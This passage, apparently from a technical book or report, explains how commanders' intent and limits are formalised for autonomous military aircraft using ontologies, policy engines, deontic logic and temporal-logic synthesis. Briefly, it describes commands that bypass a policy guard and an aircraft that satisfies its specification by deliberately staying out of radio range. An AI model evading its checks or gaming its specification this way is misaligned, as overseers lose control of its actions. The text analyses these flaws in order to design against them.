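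- ∀x (Bridge(x) → Crossing(x))
- ∀x (Ford(x) → Crossing(x))
- ∀x ∀v (Ford(x) ∧ Depth(x) ≤ WadingDepth(v) → CanCross(v, x))

The first two rules make every bridge and every ford a crossing. The third allows a vehicle v to use a ford x if the water is no deeper than the vehicle can wade. A complete version would also check the width of the track and the firmness of the banks. With these rules, software that has ruled out the bridge can search its map for other crossings and find the ford, even though the order doesn't mention it. It could find a second ford in the same way, or a ferry if the ontology had a rule for ferries.

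Logic also exposes choices that English hides. "A crossing that every vehicle can use" has two readings:

- ∃x (Crossing(x) ∧ ∀v (InConvoy(v) → CanCross(v, x)))
- ∀v (InConvoy(v) → ∃x (Crossing(x) ∧ CanCross(v, x)))

The first formula requires a single crossing that every vehicle in the convoy can use. The second is also true if the lorries can wade the ford and the cars, which are too low for it, can use a footbridge that would hold them but not the lorries. The convoy's commander decides whether it may split up, so whoever writes the formula has to ask.

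Another decision is how to treat facts that nobody has recorded. A database query usually treats a missing fact as false, while most ontology languages treat it as unknown. If nobody has inspected the ford yet, a program that treats missing facts as false concludes that there is no usable crossing and stops looking. A program that treats them as unknown leaves the question open, so there is still a reason to send the aircraft there.

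Orders also depend on time. The JC3IEDM incorporates an algebra by the computer scientist James Allen, with seven basic relations between two periods. One period can come before another, end exactly when it starts, overlap it, fall within it, start with it, finish with it or coincide with it. Suppose the airspace over the village is closed only until 05:15. The aircraft would reach the ford at 05:17 and could fly straight home by 05:30. The closure comes *before* that leg, so the 30 km flight would be legal. These relations give the order of events but not the gaps between them. The inspection would still count as before the convoy's departure if it ended at 06:29, which is why Tolk and colleagues want exact times in the language as well.

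George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* project borrows an idea from computer networking, where an administrator states the desired result and software works out the configuration. The project aims to create several pathways to a commander's intent across distributed systems and to reallocate tasks as conditions change. A second pathway is useful only if the software can recognise that it leads to the same result. For the aircraft, that means recognising the ford as a crossing, so such a system would still need the knowledge that an ontology contains.

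Controlled English is a more readable alternative to formal logic, which few officers would want to check under time pressure. It restricts vocabulary and sentence patterns so that each permitted sentence has exactly one formal meaning. The rule for fords might become "if a crossing is a ford and the depth of the ford is at most the wading depth of a vehicle then the vehicle can use the crossing". An officer could find an error in this sentence, even though it is clumsy.

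Readability is especially useful when many people work on a plan. *Interoperable Framework for Distributed Coalition Planning* (2012) describes a shift in planning from small teams in one room to large, culturally diverse teams in different places. A headquarters plans in response to the command intent and may pass the result to a lower headquarters for more detail, while supporting functions such as logistics make their own plans. At each stage, a person has to understand the text and a program has to process it. The weakness of controlled English is that it looks like ordinary English. A reader may give "usable" its everyday meaning when the software has only the rule about depth, and a writer can easily write sentences that don't fit the permitted patterns.

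### What the trials connected

In 2006 NATO set up a research group, MSG-048, to find out whether a battle management language could connect the C2 systems and simulations of different nations. In its first big demonstration, in Florida in 2007, three national C2 systems worked with three national simulations through a shared web service. De Reus and colleagues count eight software systems from five nations in all.

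The scenario was a brigade operation to secure an airport near the Caspian Sea. The brigade commander had to choose between a Dutch and a Norwegian battalion for part of the force. Both battalions planned the same assignment, and the commander was to consider the simulated results of their plans when choosing.

De Reus and colleagues describe the result as successful interoperation: software from five countries exchanged orders that the simulations could use. Communication was one-way because the language did not yet include reports. For 2008 the group added reports on tasks, events and the status of units, with a field for the reliability of the source and the certainty of the content. An aircraft that can only estimate the depth of a ford from a picture needs such a field to show that its report is uncertain. George Mason University's *BML Papers and Presentations* lists a longer experiment,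 held over a week at the university's Manassas campus in November 2009.

Heffner and Gupton credit early research on the language with shorter preparation, more realistic training and lower costs because simulations needed fewer operators. The developers had wanted these benefits, but none of them measures whether a simulated company did what its commander meant. A trial could test this by having officers compare their own intent with the decisions the simulated unit made after something went wrong, as Shattuck did with human subordinates.

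Meanwhile, the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) began work in March 2006 on a common version called the Coalition Battle Management Language, or C-BML. *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase 1 Specification Development* (Blais, Diallo and colleagues, 2008) describes three planned phases, which would produce a data model, a grammar and an ontology, in that order. From the start, C-BML's scope included robots as well as C2 systems and simulations.

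The first phase took more than six years to pass its ballot. It gave developers a vocabulary and building blocks based on the five Ws, but no rules for combining them into valid sentences. Heffner and Gupton blame much of the trouble on the lack of an agreed list of user requirements. They also describe the schema, the file that defines valid messages, as hand-made, complex and hard to change.

Commander's intent was one of the unsettled needs. In 2013 it was still generally sent as free text, as were rules of engagement. Heffner and Gupton asked whether simulations needed either as input and found no clear answer. A formal statement of purpose has no effect on a simulated company that only follows its listed tasks. The language had been developed around users who could manage without intent, the part of the order that an autonomous aircraft needs most.

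SISO published this first phase in 2014 and replaced C-BML in 2020 with a new standard, C2SIM. C2SIM combines orders and reports with a related language for setting up the initial scenario, and its core is an ontology that users can extend for particular domains. Two more NATO groups, MSG-085 and MSG-145, continued the trials during those years. Real robots have had a small part in this history. In the early 2010s, researchers at Schade's institute used battle management language to task small groups of robots, and NATO's modelling and simulation centre in Rome has worked on a C2SIM extension for autonomous systems. This work remained experimental, and armed forces do not routinely command robots in either language.

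### Starting from the grammar or from the data

Designers of these languages disagreed about where to begin. Schade and Hieb started with the sentences that soldiers use in orders and wrote a grammar for them. Andreas Tolk and others started with the data model, reasoning that a system can interpret only the information its data model can represent. Hieb and Schade argued in 2007 that data models such as the JC3IEDM were not expressive enough for exchanging intent.

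Two years later, Schade, Hieb and Tolk described the failures of both approaches together. The grammar refers to objects only by name. If the aircraft's order contains "Bridge1", every connected system must use that name for the same bridge, or communication fails. The data model can instead identify the bridge by its type, position and other properties. The grammar's expressions are also structured differently from the data model's records, so a programmer has to write a translation and supply information missing from the order.

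The data model has the opposite problem. In the grammar, the order to block at phase line Tulip forms a tree, with separate branches for the verb, the place and the time. The JC3IEDM stores the verb and the start time in one record and the place across several others, and the links between them don't form a tree. It only loosely connects "no later than" to the time it modifies. A program can therefore store every piece and still have difficulty recovering the sentence. Any language built on the model will also lack the concepts missing from it.

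Schade and colleagues recommend combining the grammar with the data model. The grammar would govern the order down to its main parts, such as the place and the start time. Each of these parts would be a "transactional", a complete package of data defined by the model. The word "Bridge1" in the aircraft's order would then carry the bridge's type, position and any other data the receiving system needs. This keeps the structure that officers recognise and makes clear to the software which bridge is meant. The combination does not supply concepts missing from both, and a general military data model probably does not include "usable by this convoy" or "known to the convoy commander".

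The builder of a single aircraft can start with the grammar, because a dozen verbs and a short list of local names will cover the aircraft's tasks. That is no longer enough when a second nation's C2 system joins the operation, because Bridge1 may be a different bridge on that system's map.

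## Setting limits that software can check

Even a grammatically perfect order doesn't specify how far the aircraft may go when it changes its plan. Developers write such limits as rules and have separate software check each action against them. If entering the closed airspace over the village only deducted points from a plan's score, the planner would still take that short route whenever the gain was large enough, as it might be with a relief convoy waiting.

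Unlike a branch in the plan, such a rule also covers flights nobody had thought of at 05:00, like one to a second ford or a ferry.

### Permission, prohibition and obligation

Deontic logic is the logic of what an agent may, must and must not do. In its standard form, obligation is enough to define the other two. If O(a) means that action a is obligatory, then:

- a is forbidden when O(¬a) holds, meaning that the agent must not do a
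- a is permitted when O(¬a) does not hold

Under this definition, anything that no rule forbids is permitted. That default may suit a citizen but is risky for an aircraft, whose rules may have gaps. Software engineers therefore usually let the user choose whether the machine may do anything not forbidden or only what someone has expressly allowed.

A policy is a machine-checkable rule that permits, forbids or requires an action under stated conditions. KAoS, a set of policy services that Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, has four types of policy.

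| Type of policy | Effect | Example for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorisation | Permits an action | It may inspect any crossing in the river sector |
| Negative authorisation | Forbids an action | It may not enter the airspace over the village |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | It must report as soon as it regains radio contact |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | It need not report while the convoy is keeping radio silence |

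### Rules kept outside the agent

KAoS keeps its policies outside the agents they govern. When the aircraft's planner proposes a flight from the ford straight home, a system of this kind deals with the proposal in five steps:

1. A small program known as a guard intercepts the proposed action before the autopilot receives it.
2. The guard describes the action by who is acting, what they intend to do, and where and in what circumstances.
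3. It looks up every policy whose description covers that action.
4. If those policies disagree, it applies the one with the highest precedence.
5. It passes the action on or blocks it, and starts any other action that a policy now requires.

The descriptions come from an ontology, so a policy about crossings also covers fords. Users fill in forms on a screen and the software writes the logic. They can change a policy while the system is running, without changing the agents' code. The agents don't have to cooperate, which is useful when one of them comes from another country or has a fault. In the Coalition Agents Experiment, a military demonstration from the early 2000s set in an invented African country, one nation's software agent began to use too much of a shared computer's capacity, and the policy services cut its share.

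The guard can stop only the commands that pass through it. If the autopilot has a built-in emergency routine that flies straight home when the battery runs low, that routine's commands bypass the guard, so the guard cannot keep the flight out of the closed airspace. The builder has to find every route to the motors that avoids the guard before relying on the policies.

The same group later moved from software agents to robots. In *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*, Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues required robots to take direction from authorised humans at any time, whether by remote control, detailed instructions or high-level guidance. In one exercise, two people and five robots, in mixed sub-teams, had to find and catch an intruder on a Navy pier. KAoS policies covered matters ranging from use of the radio network to coordination within the team.

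Teamwork needs obligations as well as prohibitions. In work partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Laboratory, Johnson, Feltovich and colleagues compared a robot's role to that of a receiver in American football, who must run the specified route. Teammates can then make plans that rely on his doing so. The pier exercise showed that one policy system could govern several real robots outdoors. It did not show how much the policies helped, because the team did not also hunt the intruder without them.

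### Changing how much the machine may decide

Adjustable autonomy means changing, before or during a mission, which decisions a machine may take by itself. Bradshaw's group distinguished changes in what is permitted, what is possible and what is required. An operator can permit the aircraft to inspect the ford. A second aircraft that relays radio messages makes it possible to ask for approval from the bridge. Waiving the requirement to ask has much the same practical effect as the relay, but it needs no second aircraft and leaves the commander with less control.

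*Kaa* (2005) added a program that can make such changes itself. It computes the best choice on average using influence diagrams, which connect decisions, uncertain events and the value of each outcome. If an agent needs approval and nobody answers, for example, the program could compare the disadvantages of waiting with the risk of letting the agent go ahead.

A program that can relax any rule when the expected benefit is high enough protects the village no better than a planner that deducts points. The commander therefore has to say which rules the program may change. These could reasonably include the need for approval, but not the airspace closure, which is a legal limit.

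### Three rules for the aircraft

The rules below use a simplified notation. A higher number means higher precedence.

```
AIRSPACE   forbid   UAS1  fly through Village-Airspace        precedence 3

RESERVE    require  UAS1  fly straight home                   precedence 2
           when range left <= straight distance home + 4 km

APPROVAL   forbid   UAS1  begin a task not in its order       precedence 1
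           unless Cdr or Duty-Operator has approved it
```

Before take-off, the engine compares the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if they apply to the same aircraft, have opposite effects, and cover at least one action in common. AIRSPACE and APPROVAL both forbid actions, so they cannot conflict. RESERVE and APPROVAL do not conflict either, because the flight home that RESERVE requires is already in the order, so APPROVAL does not apply to it. RESERVE and AIRSPACE do conflict, because RESERVE requires the aircraft to fly straight home, AIRSPACE forbids it to cross the village, and the straight route home from the ford crosses the village. The engine needs a map to detect this conflict, because it cannot determine from an ontology alone what ground a route crosses.

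AIRSPACE has the higher precedence, so the flight over the village is forbidden. KAoS can resolve such a conflict by narrowing the lower-precedence rule to the cases where the two do not overlap. RESERVE would then apply only where the straight route home avoids the village, and the rules would be consistent.

The aircraft now has no rule that makes it leave the ford. Suppose it arrives with 23 km of range, the lawful route home is 17 km, and it circles while waiting for a broken-down lorry to move. After six minutes of circling it can just get home with nothing in reserve, and after seven it can no longer get home lawfully.

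RESERVE should instead require the aircraft to take the shortest *permitted* route home once its remaining range falls to the length of that route plus 4 km. The aircraft would then leave after two minutes, at 05:19, and land at 05:36 with 4 km of range left. This change removes the conflict without precedence. An engine that settles conflicts automatically should therefore still show them to someone, because a conflict often means that a rule's author forgot something.

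APPROVAL is a different kind of rule from the other two because it concerns who may decide. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, proposed RECITAL, a language that joins rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfer of authority. People nearly always receive these as separate streams of information, which McDermott and Folds call a common cause of control failures. They took the intent part from Gustavsson's work and placed all three in a model of who controls what at each level of an organisation.

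The paper's example is a Tesla that changes lanes by itself. Switching off the driver's confirmation transfers authority to the car, the chosen settings express the driver's intent, and the manual contains the rules. For the aircraft, the same scheme would keep the purpose, the airspace closure and the name of whoever can approve a new task in one record. If the duty operator hands over to a colleague at 05:10, that record has to change, even though the purpose and the closure stay the same.

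RECITAL also shows different users different amounts of detail, so the convoy commander might see only "ford usable" while the operator sees the route and the remaining range. RECITAL is a conceptual model with a prototype interface, and McDermott and Folds say that more research is needed to establish how well this layering works for human-machine teams.

### Success, failure and exception

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have built limits into the mission order itself. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a study that Raytheon funded, describes the result, the Mission Execution Ontology. Curtis Blais had also worked on battle management language.

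The school's experience with two underwater vehicles explains the design. In the 1990s, Phoenix carried a program that reasoned in first-order logic, and the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, moved through a fixed diagram of mission phases, so the researchers could check every possible outcome. When they later added ethical limits, success and failure were no longer enough as outcomes for a phase, so they added "exception" for cases in which the vehicle has broken a limit or is about to.

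For the aircraft, the first phase might be to find out whether the convoy can use the bridge. If the phase succeeds, the aircraft moves on to the report, and if it fails, the aircraft inspects the ford. If an exception occurs, such as new airspace restrictions on the way, the aircraft holds its position or waits for instructions. A mission with eight phases and three outcomes for each has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of outcomes if no phase repeats, so a computer can check them all in moments. Repeated phases need a stopping condition, such as a time limit.

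The planner writes the phases in a language for uncrewed vehicles, and software converts them into an ontology of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. Standard tools can then check the order for contradictions and answer questions about it, such as whether it meets all its preconditions. The planner then runs the mission in simulation.

Brutzman and colleagues chose four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty.

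| Scenario | Job of the uncrewed vehicles | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Help to recover a sailor near the ship | Close coordination with people |
| Lifeboat | Find and follow a drifting lifeboat and relay messages | Distance from the commander |
| Pirate boats | Warn off pirates attacking a merchant ship, and use force if authorised | Restraint over a long mission |
| Hospital ship | Respond to a warship's signals coming from a hospital ship | Deliberate deception |

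In the last scenario, an enemy has made the hospital ship give off the signals of a warship. Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders. The first has the robots react at once, so they attack a protected ship. The second requires a human to confirm the identification and authorise any force, which prevents the attack.

The researchers developed the sailor-overboard mission furthest, with queries, generated code and a simulation. The comparison in the hospital-ship scenario follows from the way they drew the two decision diagrams. It is a good argument for putting the check in the order, but it does not measure how often a tired officer looking at the same false signals would confirm the wrong identification. The researchers conclude that humans can keep ethical control of distant vehicles through well-defined orders and secure communications. Their work best supports the claim about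 orders, since the tools can show that an order is free of contradictions before anyone launches a vehicle.

### A governor for lethal force

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an early architecture for the hardest case, a robot that could use lethal force. In work for the US Army from 2007 onwards, he placed an "ethical governor" between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The governor lets the action through only if it breaks none of the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war, *and* at least one rule of engagement specifically requires it:

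permitted(a) ⇔ no prohibition forbids a ∧ some obligation requires a

A further step estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a way to reduce it. Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one case, a drone found enemy fighters gathered at a cemetery, and the governor withheld permission because of the location.

Under the double condition, an action that no rule mentions stays blocked, which reverses the default of standard deontic logic. The condition would suit any step by the reconnaissance aircraft that is hard to undo, such as reporting the ford as usable, which could send a convoy into the water.

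The main criticism, which the British roboticist Noel Sharkey pressed for years, is about the governor's inputs. Its checks depend on identifying civilians and on deciding how much military advantage justifies how much harm. Sharkey argued that no sensor or program could do the first reliably, and that the second calls for human judgement. If the inputs were wrong, the governor could approve an unlawful attack, which would then appear to have passed a test.

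Arkin replied that robots should be judged against human soldiers, who act out of fear, anger and revenge. He cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He would confine such robots to narrow situations, and has supported a moratorium until they can outperform people. His reply answers anyone who demands that a machine be perfect, but it does not answer Sharkey's objection about inputs, because a simulation gives the governor facts it would lack on a battlefield. Whether a state may approve such a weapon is a separate legal question.

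### From written rules to logic

All these systems need someone to write the rules, which is slow and expensive. *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)* (Grosof, 2024) estimated that one fully tested logical statement costs between $100 and $10,000 and takes days to months to produce. Benjamin Grosof managed the CODORD programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme aimed to turn ordinary English about obligations, permissions and prohibitions into logic automatically (DARPA, 2024).

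Commander's intent was one of the reasons for it. In DARPA's *Teaching AI what it should and shouldn't do*, Marine colonel Robert Gerbracht said he would need assurance that an AI helping with orders would convey his intent in the spirit in which he gave it.

Grosof's example shows how much a translator has to add. The English version is a revocable order in which Colonel Smith permits Major Kinjay to drop equipment by air if an operation is approved. The logical version names the order and marks it as a default, so a stronger rule can override it later. It also restricts the drop to a numbered map sector, which the translator must have known from another source because the English sentence does not mention it.

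The solicitation, DARPA's *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, planned two 12-month phases starting in February 2025. Software was to generate 40 per cent of the logical statements in the final, corrected version by the end of the first phase, and 80 per cent by the end of the second. In the first phase, errors could be up to three times as common as with manual work, and the job could take up to twice as much labour. The second phase had to match manual work on both measures. Meeting every target would therefore guarantee only the same accuracy and labour as manual work, though with less need for trained logicians.

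The contractors' published results show how hard the problem is. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, University of Southern California, 2025) used a language model to select the relevant rules from a long text and translate them into a logic program in which exceptions override general rules. A logic engine ran the program, and the model used the results to judge whether a claim followed from the text. Overall performance improved by 11.84 per cent across four sets of test questions, on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and *Dungeons & Dragons*. On questions about exceptions, it improved by at most 5.5 per cent over the best alternative.

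Two features of this design would worry a military user. The language model gives the final answer, so the logic engine does not guarantee it. The system also discards any rule that does not compile. If the discarded rule were the airspace closure, the remaining program would run without error and permit the flight over the village. Nananukul and colleagues were answering questions about texts, where a lost rule leads only to a wrong answer. A guard on an aircraft should not start if any rule is missing.

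*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems from US tax, housing and immigration rules and airline baggage policies. The best score on the hard tax calculations was 44.4 per cent, from a model that wrote a logic program for each case. That score is weak evidence of how well models handle routine rules, because it covers only 35 problems, which the researchers picked for their difficulty.

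The error analysis is more useful to a builder. Three leading models failed some of the hard housing problems on every attempt, and more than 90 per cent of those failures came from using the wrong rule. In the tax calculations without worked examples, 52 per cent of such failures came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts.

One remedy is to let the model search the rules as it works instead of giving it the whole text at once. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) found that this raised GPT-5.2's score on hard tax calculations from 30 to 60 per cent but lowered the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's from 34 to 11 per cent. An aircraft that has to carry its model on board is more likely to use a small one. Newer models may well do better, and the GPT models ran with their reasoning setting off, but Dou and colleagues advise against letting current models decide high-stakes cases alone.

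None of these tests involved a military order. DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity*, the programme's web page, names rules of engagement and commander's intent as possible uses. It lists the contractors' papers but gives no scores from the independent evaluation promised in the solicitation.

### When every rule works and the result is wrong

Some limits use words that no translation can make exact. Suppose the commander tells the aircraft not to fly near the village. An engineer might enter 500 metres, and the software would block a flight at 499 metres but allow one at 501. If the concern is noise, height and wind matter more than that boundary. If it is privacy, the direction of the camera matters most. The engineer has to find out what the limit is meant to prevent before choosing a number.

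"Proportionate" is harder for software to check, because it requires comparing two things, such as military advantage and harm to civilians, that have no common unit. A builder can have the engine block any action that depends on such a word and refer it to a person. This requires a radio link, so before a flight beyond radio range, the commander has to replace the word with a narrower rule.

Correct rules also fail when the facts are wrong. The lorries can wade through 60 cm of water, and the aircraft estimates from its pictures that the ford is 50 cm deep, so under the rule for fords the convoy can cross. If the estimate could be 20 cm out, the water may be 70 cm deep. The builder can guard against this by having the aircraft test the worst case too and report the ford as uncertain. Such a safety margin does not help when the system mistakes one kind of thing for another, as with the hospital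 ship, where the signals really were a warship's and only the conclusion was false.

Finally, sensible rules can block the action the commander wanted. At the ruined bridge, APPROVAL forbids the aircraft to start on the ford without permission. RESERVE rules out the detour into radio range to ask for permission, because the detour would leave only 3.6 km. The aircraft returns with nothing for the convoy, although the commander would gladly have given permission.

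A check for conflicts between pairs of rules would not find this, because no rule requires what another forbids. The engine might not even notice in flight until the aircraft was on its way to the ford, since it judges one action at a time; a guarantee over the whole mission takes a formal specification of the mission. Here, the commander can solve the problem with a fourth rule that gives the approval in advance:

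```
FORD-OK    permit   UAS1  inspect any Crossing in River-Sector  precedence 2
           when Bridge1 is unusable
```

FORD-OK conflicts with APPROVAL, and the engine applies FORD-OK because it has higher precedence. The aircraft flies on to the ford and returns home around the village. Neither AIRSPACE nor RESERVE prohibits this flight.

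## Specifying a mission in logic and generating a controller from it

A builder who wants a guarantee over the whole flight, which a policy engine cannot give, can describe the mission in temporal logic. This logic expresses statements about order in time, such as "always avoid this area" or "eventually reach that point". Before take-off, software works out what the aircraft should do in every situation the description allows. The result is a correct-by-construction controller, which comes with a proof that it meets the specification if the stated assumptions hold.

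### The mission as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a flight as a sequence of steps. At each step, some basic statements are true and the rest are false. For the aircraft, *h* means that it is at home, *b* that it is at the bridge, *f* that it is at the ford and *v* that it is in the village airspace. Four operators connect the steps:

- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step
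- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step
- ○p, "next p": p holds at the next step
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that

The order to visit the bridge, come home and never enter the closed airspace becomes:

`◇(b ∧ ◇h) ∧ □¬v`

If the aircraft finds the bridge destroyed and flies straight home, both visits happen in the right order and *v* is never true. The flight satisfies the formula, but the convoy has no crossing.

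The commander can rule this out by adding a second formula:

`□((b ∧ bridge_out) → ◇(f ∧ ◇h))`

Whenever the aircraft is at the bridge and the bridge is out, it must now fly to the ford and then home. The 34 km flight satisfies both formulas. But the new formula is just another branch, because someone had to foresee a destroyed bridge, define `bridge_out` and connect it to the ford.

LTL also does not measure time, so an aircraft that flew home at 05:24 and went to the ford at noon would satisfy both formulas. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two extensions that add timing. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so that ◇[0,60] *report* requires a report within 60 minutes of take-off. Signal temporal logic also covers continuous quantities such as distance, and it has a measure, called robustness, of how far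 a flight satisfies or breaks a requirement. For "always keep at least 4 km of range", robustness is the smallest margin during the flight, which is +2 km for the 34 km flight and about −0.4 km for the flight that first turns back to ask permission. Because signal temporal logic is more expressive, no algorithm can solve every synthesis problem in it.

### A game against the environment

Reactive synthesis generates a controller that responds to what the machine senses. It treats the mission as a game in which the environment tries to make the robot fail:

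1. The builder divides the map into regions and records which ones are neighbours.
2. The builder separates the statements the aircraft controls, such as its position, from those it only senses, such as the state of the bridge.
3. At each step of the game, the environment picks any sensor values that the assumptions allow. The aircraft then picks any move that its own rules allow.
4. The algorithm finds every state from which the aircraft can meet its goals whatever the environment picks.
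5. If the aircraft can win from every possible start, the algorithm stores a suitable move for each state. These moves are the winning strategy, and the program that carries them out is the controller.
6. Otherwise the specification is unrealizable, and the algorithm reports that no controller exists.

A simplified specification for the aircraft might look like this:

```
ASSUMPTIONS   ¬out   at take-off
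              □(¬b → (○out ↔ out))

GUARANTEES    □¬v
              □◇(h ∧ bridge_seen ∧ (out → ford_seen))
```

Here `out` means that the camera has shown the bridge to be destroyed. The second assumption lets `out` change only when the aircraft is at the bridge. If the builder used the bridge's real state instead, the controller could send the aircraft straight to the ford at 05:00, using information that nobody has yet. The statements `bridge_seen` and `ford_seen` record whether the aircraft has visited each place, and they stay true once they become true. □◇ means "again and again", and an aircraft that has finished its job and stays at home meets that goal at every step.

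The whole specification has the form *assumptions → guarantees*, which is also true if the assumptions are false. The guarantees therefore need not hold if the environment breaks an assumption. If the specification is careless, the robot can even satisfy it by breaking an assumption itself. Suppose the builder assumes that the aircraft repeatedly regains radio contact. The aircraft can make this false by circling out of radio range indefinitely, and so satisfy the specification without doing its job.

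It would be better to specify the purpose, which is that the convoy commander eventually knows of a usable crossing. But the algorithm would reject this goal because the environment can make both crossings unusable. The builder could assume that at least one crossing is usable, but if neither is, the controller no longer guarantees anything, including that the aircraft comes home. The other option is to require a report on every crossing on the map, which the aircraft can guarantee, but then the builder is specifying a task instead of the purpose in order to get a guarantee.

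### The cost of finding a strategy

*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) is the standard source for the time complexity of the general problem. In the worst case, the time needed is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, growing roughly as 2^(2ⁿ). This is 65,536 for n = 4 and over 4 billion for n = 5.

This figure looks worse than it is. *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* points out that researchers measure the computation needed for synthesis against the size of the specification alone, but measure the computation needed to check a finished program against the size of both the specification and the program. For some specifications, every correct program is itself doubly exponential in size, so checking a hand-written one would also take a great deal of computation. Still, the result discouraged many engineers from trying synthesis.

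A restricted class of formulas, General Reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), made the method practical. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give the full account of an algorithm that several of them had first published in 2006. The goals of both players have this form:

`(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)`

If the environment keeps meeting its m conditions, the system must keep meeting its n goals. The specification separately defines the starting positions and permitted moves of these two players. Solving a game with N states takes a number of operations proportional to m × n × N², where each operation acts on a whole set of states. Bloem and colleagues tested the method on hardware, including the arbiter that decides which component may use a shared data bus.

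N itself can grow quickly. Suppose the aircraft's map has 150 cells, its remaining range takes 41 values from 0 to 40 km, and each of the two crossings is unseen, usable or unusable. That gives 150 × 41 × 9 = 55,350 states. A second aircraft with its own position and range raises the number to about 340 million.

### Herding animals and watching roads

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), partly funded by the US Army Research Office, applied GR(1) to mobile robots. In the simplest example, a robot searches four of 12 regions for a character called Nemo. If it finds him, it stops and turns on its camera, and if he disappears, it resumes the search. The generated controller chooses the next region, and separate low-level controllers steer the robot there.

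Their hardest example has 35 regions and a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points under ten restrictions. In the first version, the robot had to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse, and any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat. It could never herd a cat and a dog at once. If a dog and a cat appeared together, the robot could not obey all three rules, so the algorithm produced no controller until the researchers added an exception for cats that appear with dogs. Each rule looks reasonable alone, so a person reading the list could easily miss the conflict.

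A desktop computer of the time needed a few seconds to generate a controller with a few hundred states and about an hour for one with 50,000. The single aircraft above would be near that limit. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and a fully known map. They illustrated their controllers with sample runs and left experiments with a range of robots for later.

Laura Humphrey of the US Air Force Research Laboratory worked with Wolff and Topcu on a problem closer to the convoy's. Their 2014 paper, *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, plans flights for several aircraft watching a road network with restricted zones. They divided time into 60-second steps and placed points along the roads 1.5 km apart, the distance an aircraft covers in one step at 90 km/h.

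Humphrey and colleagues obtained plans from a model checker, a program that searches a system for behaviour that breaks a specification. They gave it the negation of the specification they wanted, so any behaviour that broke the negation was a valid plan.

In one test, four aircraft had to reach the same point at the same time from four directions, with separation rules for several pairs. The table shows how many seconds two search algorithms took when the rules covered four pairs.

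| Grid | Binary decision diagrams | Satisfiability solver |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 10.5 | 0.076 |
| 5 × 5 | 492 | 0.277 |

Without the separation rules, the decision diagrams were faster. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than the size of the map, and an operator cannot know in advance which one to use. A third method looked for the best plan instead of any valid one, but it finished in reasonable time only for fairly short formulas. In the researchers' experience, operators reject poor plans and don't tolerate slow tools.

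A plan found this way is a single sequence of moves, with no alternative if a bridge is destroyed. Humphrey and colleagues named reactive synthesis as one way to handle unknown and changing surroundings.

### Formulas that engineers can reuse

Their paper also lists standard formulas for aircraft missions, including one with a trap. A natural way to write "visit 1, then 2, then 3" is:

`◇(w1 ∧ ◇(w2 ∧ ◇w3))`

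An aircraft that visits points 2, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, satisfies the formula, which requires a visit to 2 *after* 1 but does not forbid an earlier one. The author has to add `¬w2 U w1` to forbid the earlier visit.

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) presents a catalogue of tested templates meant to help engineers avoid such mistakes. It derives 22 patterns, such as patrolling, visiting places in strict order and reacting to an event, from 245 mission requirements found in a search of 306 robotics papers. Each pattern has a formula and a description in words. A tool combines the patterns through a restricted form of English, which robot-tasking interfaces have also used.

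They then tested the catalogue on other missions. Its patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications (92 per cent). Most of the 441 written requirements they examined were ambiguous. Real robots also carried out plans for five missions that the researchers had defined with Bosch and PAL Robotics.

The 92 per cent measures how many existing formulas the patterns cover, not how often someone with a purpose in mind picks the right pattern. Even a correct template can fail in a new setting. For example, to stop the aircraft from going home before it has seen the bridge, a builder might add `¬h U b`, but this is false from the first step because the aircraft starts at home.

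Sequences remain awkward to specify even with templates. According to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), writing them in pure logic produces long formulas that hide what the author meant, and requires extra statements to serve as memory. The aircraft's specification already has two such statements, and a commander checking it for errors would have to understand them.

### When no controller exists

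In *Synthesis of Designs* (2006), Amir Pnueli, who introduced temporal logic to computer science, suggested using synthesis to generate small components automatically and to check early whether a specification is realizable. This check may matter more to a commander because it finds the kind of conflict that the policy engine missed.

Suppose the specification requires the aircraft to inspect the ford if the bridge is out. It includes the AIRSPACE, RESERVE and APPROVAL rules from the previous section, but not the advance permission in FORD-OK. RESERVE uses the shortest permitted route home. The operator approves every request, but only after hearing that the bridge is out. No controller can satisfy this specification, and the algorithm can report this before 05:00.

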